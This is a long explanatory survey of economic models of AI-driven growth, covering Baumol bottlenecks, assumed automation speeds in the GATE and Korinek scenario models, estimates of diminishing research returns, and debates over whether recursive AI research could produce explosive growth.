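Nordhaus looked for Baumol's effect in American spending on 89 kinds of consumer goods and services since 1929. The goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as the effect predicts, but the shift slowed growth in consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. In six categories based on information technology, prices fell and shares rose throughout the period. The effect has therefore been small so far, but it would be stronger with larger differences in productivity.

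*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu make the optimists' case in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, arguing that automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. Under the ceiling formula, with a σ of 0.5 and workers moving freely between tasks, automating the first 5 percent of tasks can raise output by 11 percent, while going from 90 to 95 percent can quadruple it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if machines can eventually do everything, it is hard to construct a case without explosive growth.

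Jones draws the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. If most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, that gain won't arrive until machines have taken over nearly all tasks. He adds that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay the benefits, because damaging just one essential part of the economy, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

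Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use simulations with GATE to argue that Baumol effects are overrated. At GATE's default σ, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, but exceeding 30 percent a year requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of them. Potlogea and Ho then made the assumptions more conservative, so that nobody moves to another task, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and AI developers capture only part of the value they create. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

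The ceiling formula is consistent with these results. Weak links limit how far output can rise before more tasks are automated, and the speed of automation determines how soon output reaches that limit. At a σ of 0.61, free automation of 30 percent of tasks can raise output to about 2.5 times its original level if workers move to the remaining tasks. An economy that gets there in five years grows at 20 percent a year, and one that takes fifty years grows at less than 2 percent.

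The fast growth in Potlogea and Ho's results therefore comes largely from GATE's assumption that automation moves quickly. They call GATE's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 far too aggressive to be plausible. Their results show that a σ well below 1 is compatible with a few years of extraordinary growth, but are not evidence that such growth will happen.

### Nordhaus's tests

In Nordhaus's simulation of a growth explosion, labour stays constant, information technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even though labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

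This model predicts several trends in economic statistics before the explosion. Nordhaus checked for them in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015, and added a test for productivity growth that the official figures might have missed. He defined a singularity as the point when growth passes 20 percent a year.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Estimates close to 1 | Ambiguous |
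| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| The stock of capital grows faster than output | It has grown slightly more slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | It does, but the rise is slow | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
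| Industries outside information technology show hidden productivity gains | No broad gains | Negative |

The two estimates of 100 years or more come from extending recent trends. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income, and at the recent pace the United States would reach that share around 2100. But these trends speed up in the model, so extending them at a constant pace probably gives too late a date. On the other hand, Nordhaus notes that part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors, which would make the date later.

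Nordhaus's tests are also designed to detect only one kind of explosion. Jones and Tonetti's simulation at the computer industry's speed produces an explosion with a σ of 0.3, because machines keep taking over new tasks. In the scenario where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent while growth speeds up, so Nordhaus would find no sign of an explosion in capital's share. Of the signs on his list, only accelerating productivity must eventually appear in any explosion, and it may not appear until the explosion is under way.

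## How fast and how far automation is assumed to go

No statistic records how quickly machines will take over the tasks people still do, so modellers have to assume a pace or assume something that determines it. When the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ) is below 1, much of the growth forecast follows from that choice. Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks every year, displaced workers move to the tasks that are left, and investors supply enough machines. In the long run, output then grows at

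growth rate = percentage of remaining human tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − σ)

Korinek and Suh (2024) derive this formula in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. At a σ of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of 2 percent, about the usual rate in rich countries. Growth of 10 percent would require automating 5 percent a year at that σ, or 7 percent at a σ of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the pace of automation in American business has averaged 1.7 percent a year since 1950. By this formula, lasting growth of 10 percent would require automation three or four times as fast as that average.

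### Paths drawn by hand

Korinek and colleagues draw two S-shaped (logistic) curves, one for the share of tasks that AI affects and another for the share of work in those tasks that people do with AI. The first curve has a ceiling of 62.4 percent because it covers only cognitive work, while the second can rise to 100 percent.

Korinek and colleagues set the starting value for the tasks AI affects at 14 percent. This is the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude, counting a task at half when Claude only assists. The share averages 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others. The starting value for use, 10 percent, involves more judgement, because firms that used AI in late 2025 employed 32 percent of workers but used it for few tasks and only some of the time.

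The values they assume for 2030 then determine the speed of each curve. For the tasks AI affects, the speed is

κ = (1/3.5) · ln[ (62.4 − 14)/14 · m/(62.4 − m) ]

where m is the percentage assumed for 2030 and 3.5 is the number of years from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. The formula describes how fast the ratio of affected to unaffected cognitive tasks rises. With an m of 20 percent, the ratio rises by 15 percent a year. With 30 percent it rises by 39 percent a year, and with 50 percent it more than doubles every year. Nothing in the model explains why AI should spread at one of these speeds rather than another.

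All three scenarios have the same ceilings, so AI eventually takes over cognitive work in each, but at different times. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, but if their curves continued to 2035, people would use AI for 13, 46 and 61 percent of their work in the three scenarios. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so economic data for 2026 and 2027 will do little to show which path the economy is on.

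The formula at the start of this section depends on how much work AI does alone. Before 2030, AI takes over about 0.4 percent of people's remaining work a year in the modest scenario, 2.4 percent in the substantial one and 8.6 percent in the extreme one, not counting new tasks for people. The extreme scenario assumes that AI automates work five times as fast as all machines together have since 1950.

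### Whether task difficulty has a limit

Korinek and Suh break jobs into small steps, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank each step by the computing power a machine needs to perform it. The set of steps never changes, because in their view a new job such as writing prompts for AI only recombines old steps like drafting, reading and judging. New kinds of work therefore cannot protect workers from automation in this model.

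The difficulty of the hardest task that machines can perform grows exponentially over time, in line with computing power. How many more tasks machines can perform each year depends on how tasks are distributed by difficulty. If difficulty has no upper limit, it can follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks harder than level I is I^(−λ). When the level machines can reach grows at a rate g, the share of tasks left to humans shrinks at a rate λg and never reaches zero. Korinek and Suh set λg to 1 percent per year.

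If task difficulty has an upper limit, the automation frontier reaches it on a definite date. For this case, Korinek and Suh assume that the share of tasks left to humans falls by the same number of percentage points every year until it reaches zero. They run this version with full automation after 5 years and after 20, the ends of the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in 2023 for when AI would be able to do everything people can.

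| | No limit to difficulty | Limit reached in 20 years | Limit reached in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of tasks at the start | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| After 5 years | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| After 20 years | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Long-run growth per year | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Wages | Rise with output | Rise slightly, then collapse | Collapse after about 3 years |

Wages collapse before full automation. Once machines can do most tasks, the few that remain cannot absorb all the displaced workers, so some people do work that a machine could do equally well. Workers then earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. In a fourth simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse in this case, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when the economy has built enough machines to make people scarce again.

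The growth rate of 18 percent has nothing to do with how quickly automation arrives. It comes from a separate formula:

long-run growth = (A − ρ − δ) ÷ η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.18

Here ρ is the discount rate, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. A is the annual output of one unit of capital when machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh set A to 0.5, which means a machine then produces half its own value every year. At the start of their simulation, capital earns about 16 percent. If A were 0.3, growth after full automation would settle at 8 percent, less than half the rate when A is 0.5. Economists have never observed an economy in which machines do everything, so evidence for the value of A is hard to find.

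It is unclear whether task difficulty has a limit. Korinek and Suh reason that it may, because the human brain has finite computing power and so no human task can require more than a finite amount. They also reason that it may not, because a society may refuse to hand some tasks to machines, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In that case, what people want would limit automation, and no amount of computing power would remove that limit.

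Automation may also slow because machines run short of data to learn from. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the human share of tasks shrinks as a power law, so if it halves between years 10 and 20, it takes until year 40 to halve again. Letting data from one task help with others lowers the share but does not speed up its long-run decline. Even so, once people invest in more capital, the model produces explosive growth, and wages stagnate in the long run.

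### Automation from computing power

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) ties automation to the resources that go into AI. Davidson estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. He measures progress in effective compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. In the model, better AI attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so automation accelerates. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson estimated that going from 20 to 100 percent would take about three years and that AI would be far beyond human ability within another year.

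*GATE*, the model that Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues built at the research institute Epoch AI, uses the same approach for the whole economy. Each year an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, AI chips, research on chips, research on algorithms and ordinary capital such as buildings, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time.

At the start of 2025, a dollar bought enough chip capacity for about 10^18 calculations a year. Costs rise steeply if the planner expands the chip supply quickly, because a chip factory takes around two years to build. Each year, 30 percent of all chips wear out.

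Research then improves both algorithms and chip designs. Better algorithms raise the output of every existing chip, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips built afterwards. Algorithms initially improve by 70 percent a year and chips by 27.5 percent. Each further gain takes more research than the last, and both kinds of progress eventually reach a limit. Users can set the limit for algorithms anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times the 2025 level.

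The planner uses part of this effective compute to train AI. The share of tasks AI can do stays at 10 percent until training passes a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase in effective training compute adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task. Running a trained model for longer can also make up for a training run that is up to about 300 times too small.

The default requirement for full automation is 10^36.5 calculations, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run at the start of 2025. This default comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her reasoning on the human brain and evolution. Erdil and colleagues allow values from 10^33 to 10^41. The table shows how changing the requirement affects the path when the other settings stay at their defaults.

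| Compute for full automation | Compute at which automation starts to rise | Tasks added by each tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 22% |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10^30.6 | 15% |
| 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 11% |

Erdil and colleagues set a second parameter, the threshold, at about ten years of ordinary progress beyond 2025, and admit that the evidence for this choice is weak.

The planner uses the rest of the compute to run AI systems as digital workers. One digital worker on the easiest task takes 10^15 calculations a year, and one on the hardest takes a billion times as many. The computing power available at the start of 2025 could run about 20 billion digital workers on the task that marks 30 percent automation, compared with 3.6 billion human workers. Tasks therefore become almost free soon after AI learns to do them. Output rises towards the ceiling set by the remaining human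 tasks, and the planner invests part of the gain in more chips and research.

### What GATE predicts

This cheap digital labour helps explain Potlogea and Ho's finding that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, AI also affects 30 percent of tasks by 2030, but growth is only 5.4 percent. In that scenario, people use AI for 40 percent of the work in those tasks, and it cuts the cost by 36 percent. In GATE, adoption causes no delay and the cost falls to almost nothing.

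The implausibly high default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 also depends on the planner spending at least a fifth of world output on AI from the start. In Potlogea and Ho's more conservative runs, which include three dampening additions, investors see only a tenth of the benefits of research and think AI is equally likely to stop at 30 percent of tasks or to automate them all. Growth in these runs is still 12 percent, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak, and it passes 30 percent around full automation.

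That result is good evidence that the three additions are too weak to stop an acceleration in this model. It is weaker evidence about the real economy, because all the runs assume that AI can eventually do every task and that it needs no robots to do physical work. Korinek and colleagues assume that it does need robots. On the other hand, GATE's growth rates are too low because technology outside AI never improves in the model. Potlogea and Ho also warn that the more bottlenecks they add to slow the model's growth, the more they may be forcing it to give the answer they want.

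Epoch AI says in its documentation that the numbers depend on the inputs and are not its own forecasts. In a later article, Epoch AI describes a model with more than forty parameters and with additions that can make the simulation unstable. The direction of the model's results is therefore more reliable than any single growth rate.

### Outrunning the weak links

Growth can keep accelerating even when σ is below 1. Weak links still hold the economy back at every stage, but machines can remove them at an increasing rate. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks in one period, 3 percent in a later one and 5 percent after that. By the formula at the start of this section, growth at a σ of 0.5 then moves toward 2, 6 and finally 10 percent.

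Davidson and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a model where AI also does research. If automation advances fast enough, weak links do not prevent explosive growth, by which they mean growth whose rate keeps rising. In their simulation of a singularity within six years, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. They base the speed of automation on recent trends in AI progress, so the result depends on those trends continuing and on automation moving equally fast outside software.

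Two things can still limit growth. If people always keep some tasks, automation stops once only those tasks are left, which is why growth eventually slows in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Growth also depends on how fast the economy can add machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, even very fast automation cannot lift long-run growth above 18 percent, because people will not save enough to add machines any faster.

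### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion. They write that a textbook model produces one with parameter values that look harmless. In their view, though, double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years needs five conditions to hold at the same time:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, even though they also want goods that need human work or scarce materials.
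3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The models' results suggest that this list is too strict. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent even though AI affects no physical work and faster research adds less than 1 percent to productivity. In GATE, growth exceeds 20 percent without any technological progress outside AI. The fourth condition points to a gap in the models. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out catastrophic risks and disruption in financial markets.

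Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, so they already consider 4 to 5 percent a very large effect. At 16.6 percent a year, incomes would be ten times as high after 15 years and a hundred times as high after 30. Since growth would start from today's 2 percent, it would have to exceed 16.6 percent in later years to reach those levels. Thinking about levels is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it cannot show that a forecast is wrong. Americans in the 1870s might have found it absurd that their descendants would be twenty times as rich, but 150 years of 2 percent growth made them so.

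Moll has bet on this view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner pay $240,000 if real GDP per person in the United States rises by 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise they receive $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound after a recession does not count. At these odds, the side that expects fast growth gains on average if the chance of such a rise is above 20 percent.

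The bet does not quite test Moll and Imas's claim, since Moll would still win if growth were 12 percent, which would contradict their forecast. The bet would be very close in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where GDP per person grows by almost exactly 15 percent in the year to the start of 2030 if the population grows as fast as the labour force.

The best reply to Moll and Imas concerns their fifth condition, because meeting it would help to meet the first. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI openly plan to use their models to develop the next ones. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, which produces still better AI, and this loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.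 The evidence, according to the paper, is preliminary and sometimes mixed, and a shortage of computing power or data may slow the loop. If the loop is strong, Moll and Imas's five conditions are much more likely to hold together than if they were independent.

But Moll and Imas already assume an explosion in what AI can do. They doubt that the rest of the economy will keep up, and a faster research loop would resolve that doubt only if it also sped up adoption and physical work. If AI could do all cognitive work by 2030, but people used it for only 40 percent of that work, as in the substantial scenario, they would use AI for 25 percent of all work. That is still less than the 30 percent in the extreme scenario.

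## How hard new ideas are to find

Moll and Imas's fifth condition for double-digit growth is that AI automates research and technology improves explosively. Whether this happens depends on how fast research gets harder. If each advance makes the next one much harder, even a huge number of AI researchers will bring only modest gains. Growth models represent this with an exponent, β, in the ideas production function. Its value largely determines whether a model produces a singularity or an economy in which AI research barely affects GDP.

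### The equation and its exponents

The usual form is

growth rate of technology = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling research makes progress only 41 percent faster, because some of the added researchers work on ideas that other teams are already pursuing.

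The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. If λ is 1, a country must multiply its research effort by 2^β each time technology doubles to keep technology improving at the same percentage rate. That means 15 percent more research at a β of 0.2, twice as much at 1, and more than eight times as much at 3.1.

The table shows what happens if research effort never changes and technology starts out growing at 10 percent a year.

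| β | First doubling of technology | Second doubling | Third doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | Growth fades towards zero |
| 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 7 years | Growth stays at 10 percent |
| −1 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Technology becomes infinite after 10 years |

With a fixed research effort, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning each idea makes the next one easier to find. Nearly all the evidence puts β above zero. When research effort grows steadily, as it has for decades, technology's growth rate settles at λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β.

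AI could change this because research effort would then depend on technology itself. Imagine a fixed stock of chips running AI researchers that do all the work of improving their own software. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. R therefore rises in step with A, and if λ is 1 the equation becomes

growth rate of software = c · A^(1−β)

The value of β that separates accelerating growth from fading growth has moved from 0 to 1. At a β of 0.7, each software improvement is harder to find than the last but adds more than enough researchers to compensate, so growth accelerates. At a β of 1.3, each improvement adds too few researchers, and growth fades.

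### How economists measure β

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. It fell in every field they studied. In the American economy as a whole, it halves every 13 years, a fall of 5.3 percent a year. Dividing that rate of decline by the growth rate of technology gives β. The estimate for the whole economy is 3.1, which corresponds to technology growing by about 1.7 percent a year.

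The estimate of β for computer chips is very different, at about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over about 43 years is only 6.7 percent a year, while transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year over the same period. Dividing 6.7 by 35 gives the estimate of β.

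The two figures are less comparable than they look, because β depends on the unit used to measure technology. If a chip with twice as many transistors is only 26 percent more useful, β in terms of usefulness is 0.6 instead of 0.2. Korinek and colleagues had to convert units even for the economy-wide figure. In their model, ideas make labour more productive, and a 1 percent gain in labour productivity raises total factor productivity by only 0.6 percent, so they multiplied 3.1 by 0.6. They also measured research in money, and since a given sum hires fewer researchers as wages rise, they added 1, which gave 2.86.

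Both teams set λ to 1, which assumes no duplication. Data from a period of steady growth determine only the ratio of β to λ, so if λ were 0.5, the same figures would give a β of 1.55 for the whole economy. Whether growth eventually explodes depends only on this ratio, but λ affects how much a sudden increase in research achieves in its first years.

For AI software, the usual estimate of β is about 1, but this estimate is much weaker than the other two. Software improves when it needs less computing power to reach a given performance. In GATE, algorithms start out improving by 70 percent a year, so β is 1 if research effort also grows by 70 percent a year, 0.6 if effort grows by 40 percent, and 1.5 if it grows by 120 percent. The right value depends partly on whether research effort includes only people or also the computing power they use for experiments, which has grown faster than staff.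 The companies that have the figures publish few of them.

Uncertainty also matters most when the estimate is close to 1, because 1 is the line between accelerating and fading progress when software research is fully automated. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* reflects this uncertainty, giving odds of about 50 percent that the software loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself. The odds are about 65 percent for a loop in which AI improves chip design and about 80 percent for one in which AI produces more chips. These are judgements, and the 65 percent is cautious given a measured β of 0.2, since a fully automated loop with that value would be well on the accelerating side of 1.

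All these estimates of β also share a weakness. They come from periods when output, capital and research all grew steadily, known as a balanced growth path, but the forecasts apply them to a future in which research effort might grow tenfold within a few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research away from a balanced growth path among its unfinished tasks.

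### When feedback loops add up to an explosion

A research sector with a β well above 1 can still take part in a growth explosion if its progress helps other sectors. Davidson and colleagues, in their April 2026 working paper, model a network of sectors in which better technology in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth in the model explodes if these two feedback effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

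The condition can be worked out by hand for an economy with three technologies: AI software, chips, and general technology, which covers everything else. In this economy, AI does a fraction f of the work in each sector, and labour earns 60 percent of income. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, is 1, as in the baseline of their simulation. The amount of work AI can do equals the quality of its software times the computing power a dollar buys times spending on chips.

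Now suppose the amount of AI work rises by 1 percent for some outside reason. What comes back through the loops?

- Software research effort rises by f percent, so software eventually improves by f/β(software) percent.
- Chip research effort rises by f percent, so chips improve by f/β(chips) percent.
- General technology improves by f/β(general) percent. People invest part of the extra output in more machines, so output rises by that amount divided by 0.6.
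- AI also does a fraction f of ordinary production. Once investment has caught up, this raises output by f percent.

Better software and chips add to the amount of AI work directly, and extra output adds to it by paying for more chips. If the four effects sum to more than 1 percent, each round of the loop is larger than the one before, and growth explodes. The condition is therefore

f/β(software) + f/β(chips) + f/(0.6 · β(general)) + f > 1

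With a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general technology, the terms add up to f × (1 + 5 + 0.54 + 1), or 7.54f. The sum passes 1 when f, the share of work AI does in every sector, is only about 13 percent.

Two-thirds of that total comes from chips, and the chip estimate of 0.2 may not hold. It describes decades when transistors could still shrink, and they cannot shrink forever. The table shows how the threshold changes if chips behave like software or like the economy as a whole.

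| β for chips | Software term | Chip term | General technology term | Production term | Total | Share of work AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0.54 | 1 | 7.54 | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 3.54 | 28% |
| 3.1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 1 | 2.86 | 35% |

Changing this number nearly triples the amount of automation needed. The software estimate matters much less if chips stay at 0.2, since raising β for software from 1 to 2 then moves the threshold only from 13 to 14 percent.

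The value of β for software matters a great deal, however, for the six-year path to a singularity that Davidson and colleagues simulate, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere. The terms are then 1 for software, 0.25 for chips, 0.03 for general technology and 0.05 for production, a total of 1.33, which is well above the threshold of 1. If β for software were 1.5, the total would be 0.99 and the explosion would disappear, although growth could still speed up for a long time before it faded.

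The other sectors matter even when they are barely automated. At a β of exactly 1, fully automated software research on a fixed stock of chips improves software at a constant rate, and doubling the stock of computing power doubles that rate. Because chips keep improving and companies keep buying more of them, software progress accelerates. The faster software improves, the more the small automated part of chip research contributes.

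The condition describes where the loops lead in the long run, not how quickly they get there, and a total slightly above 1 may mean a very slow acceleration. It also assumes that AI does a fixed share of the work. If σ were 0.5, AI's share of research costs would shrink as AI became cheaper, because weak links would become more important. An initial share of 13 percent would fall below 5 percent after a 90 percent fall in the price of AI work, and the loop would weaken unless machines took over new tasks in the meantime.

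### The scenario model with almost no effect from research

Korinek also co-wrote the scenario model for 2030, in which research contributes almost nothing. Korinek and colleagues track an ideas stock, the part of technology that comes from research. By the start of 2030, this stock is 0.07 percent above its path without AI in the modest scenario, 0.20 percent in the substantial one and 0.61 percent in the extreme one. They call the small size of this effect surprising.

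The research budget explains much of it. In their model the government spends a set share of GDP on research, 3.5 percent in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI. AI therefore increases research only by making GDP larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research spending are both 32 percent higher by 2030. This raises the growth rate of ideas from 1.67 percent a year to 2.02 percent, but only for a year or two, so the total effect is small.

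With the same equation and the same β of 2.86, a tenfold increase in research effort from mid-2026 would change the answer considerably, leaving the ideas stock about 36 percent higher by 2030. In the singularity simulation, research effort can grow tenfold without taking a larger share of GDP, because making the software ten times as efficient lets the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers. The scenario model leaves out this effect, so its research effort remains tied to an economy in which physical tasks limit output.

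The time horizon also affects the results. The equation implies that a lasting 1 percent rise in research eventually raises the ideas stock by 0.35 percent, so the extreme scenario's extra research spending would eventually raise it by about 10 percent. Half of that gain takes around 14 years to arrive. If a path to a singularity starts in 2026 and takes six years, a model that stops in 2030 also ends before the singularity.

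A later end date would not turn one result into the other. In the scenario model, 1 percent more research produces 0.35 percent more ideas, which raise output, and therefore research, by at most 0.35 percent. The loop's strength is thus at most 0.35, below the threshold of 1, while in the six-year simulation it is 1.33. However long the scenario model runs, each round is at most about a third the size of the last.

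The most important difference is that ideas in the scenario model never improve AI. Research raises the productivity of everything people do but does not automate any of it. Korinek and colleagues write that the gains from AI improving itself are in effect already built into the assumed savings per task. If AI becomes as good as the extreme scenario assumes partly because AI systems helped build their successors, the benefit appears in the model as automation. The 0.61 percent therefore covers only what a richer economy's larger research budget adds.

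The difference in σ, 0.5 in one paper and 1 in the other, contributes less than one might expect. In the scenario model, a higher σ would barely change GDP by 2030, so it would barely change research spending. It would instead affect AI's share of research, which a σ of 1 keeps from shrinking as AI becomes cheap.

Davidson and colleagues point out that companies already use AI to speed up AI research, so the loop that the scenario model leaves out exists. Its strength depends on the β for software, which nobody has measured well.

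### Do explosive results balance on a knife-edge?

Samuel Hammond raised a more basic objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). If machines can do all work, output depends only on technology and on capital, which now includes AI workers:

Y = A · K^b

If b, the exponent on capital, is exactly 1, doubling capital doubles output, and the economy can grow at a steady rate forever. If b is slightly less than 1, each new machine adds a little less than the last, and growth eventually stops. If b is slightly more than 1, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite. Hammond calls this a knife-edge and regards explosive growth as a trivial consequence of the modeller's choice of exponent. Nobody can measure b for an economy that does not exist yet, so on this view the forecast is really an assumption about b.

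The reply from Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, is that b need not reach 1, because capital also pays for research. Suppose output rises by 1 percent, and with it both the stock of capital and the money spent on research. Capital raises output by b percent. Research raises technology by λ/β percent, which is 1/3.1, or about 0.32, on the economy-wide estimate. Growth is hyperbolic if

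b + λ/β > 1

so any b above 0.68 is enough. A result that holds for every value between 0.68 and 1 does not balance on a knife-edge.

How much room this leaves depends on the exponent b, the share of income that goes to things people can buy more of, including chips and robots. The rest, 1 − b, goes to things in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, and to any work that still needs people. If machines do everything and natural resources earn 5 percent of income, b is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27. If people and land together still earn 40 percent, b is 0.6 and the sum is 0.92, so growth does not explode. With b at today's capital share of 40 percent, the sum is only 0.72 even if machines do all the research, which fits Trammell and Korinek's caution about automating research alone. The argument is therefore robust to β only after machines have taken over most production.

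Hammond doubts that the 0.32 would last. He expects that if AI multiplied the number of researchers, the return on adding more would drift towards zero unless there were a major technological breakthrough. If b is 0.95, β would have to rise from 3.1 to 20 before the sum fell below 1, but if b is 0.75, it would only have to rise to 4. His objection is therefore serious at a b of 0.75 but matters very little at 0.95.

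He also argues that increasing returns in one industry may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria can invest its profits in making better pizza, but eventually some customers would rather have hamburgers, which a better pizza oven does not improve. New products therefore dilute the effect of new ideas. This is a good argument against using a β from a single industry, such as the 0.2 for chips, to forecast GDP growth. It is weaker against the 3.1, which comes from the economy as a whole and already reflects any dilution from new products.

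Even the simplest version of the model, without any research, is less sensitive to b than the word "knife-edge" implies. Suppose capital initially grows at 30 percent a year, net of 5 percent depreciation, and technology never improves. If b is 0.95, growth must eventually stop, as Hammond says, but by the time it has halved to 15 percent, the capital stock is about 72,000 times its original size. If b is 0.7, growth halves after capital has risen only six- or sevenfold. So it makes no practical difference if b is slightly below 1, but the boom ends within a decade or so if b is far below 1.

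Erdil and Besiroglu use this version as a separate argument that doesn't depend on new ideas. They estimate what it would cost to run an AI system that does the work of one person. One estimate puts the brain at 10^15 calculations per second, and at 2023 hardware prices that much computing cost about $15,000 a year. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, they calculate, an economy that saved at least 20 percent of its output would grow by more than 30 percent a year just by building more AI workers and more machines for them. Western countries have saved about 20 percent of output in the past. But at $50,000 per AI worker, by the same formula, that growth would require saving about 46 percent of output.

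Crossing the line into hyperbolic growth does not mean that anything dramatic happens soon. When the sum b + λ/β is c, the time until output becomes infinite is roughly

years = 1 ÷ ((c − 1) × current growth rate)

If c is 1.27, the model's output becomes infinite in about 19 years for an economy already growing at 20 percent a year, and in 185 years for one growing at 2 percent. If c is only 1.05, the fast-growing economy takes a century. For anyone alive now, how far c exceeds 1 and how fast the economy is growing when machines take over matter at least as much as whether c exceeds 1, which is what critics and defenders of explosive growth tend to argue about.

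Hammond's own forecast uses a different equation, based on the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity is 100 and gains 1 a year, it grows by 1 percent now and by half a percent once it has reached 200. In the American data, this yearly amount has changed only once in the past 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. Hammond expects AI to raise it again. Growth would speed up, perhaps dramatically, and then subside as the technology finished spreading. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year.

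A constant yearly gain describes the past 130 years reasonably well, but so does the ideas production function with a positive β and a growing number of researchers. Their predictions differ only when research effort starts to depend on technology, as it would if AI did the research, and no country has yet experienced this. Erdil and Besiroglu argue for the ideas production function because it also fits earlier history, including the long acceleration that ended once population growth slowed. They concede that one could reasonably give some weight to other explanations of growth, such as a country's institutions.

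Hammond doubts that such fits mean much. He quotes the economist David Deming on a long dispute about why some countries are richer than others. In that dispute, education and skills can explain anywhere from none of the gap to all of it, depending on which credible assumptions economists make about the production function. Economists have far more data on that question than on automated research.

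Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They advise against high confidence in that estimate, partly because it applies economic models to conditions in which no one has tested them. Their reasons for doubt include regulation, which could slow AI if countries coordinated for long enough, and inputs that people cannot quickly increase, such as energy and land.

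## Whether computing power limits AI research

If AI researchers run on a fixed stock of chips, software progress accelerates when β for software is below 1. This result assumes that research consists only of thinking, but AI researchers also need chips to train models to test their ideas. If a company's chips can run only a limited number of experiments, having a thousand times as many researchers may mostly lengthen the wait to run them.

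### Research with too few chips

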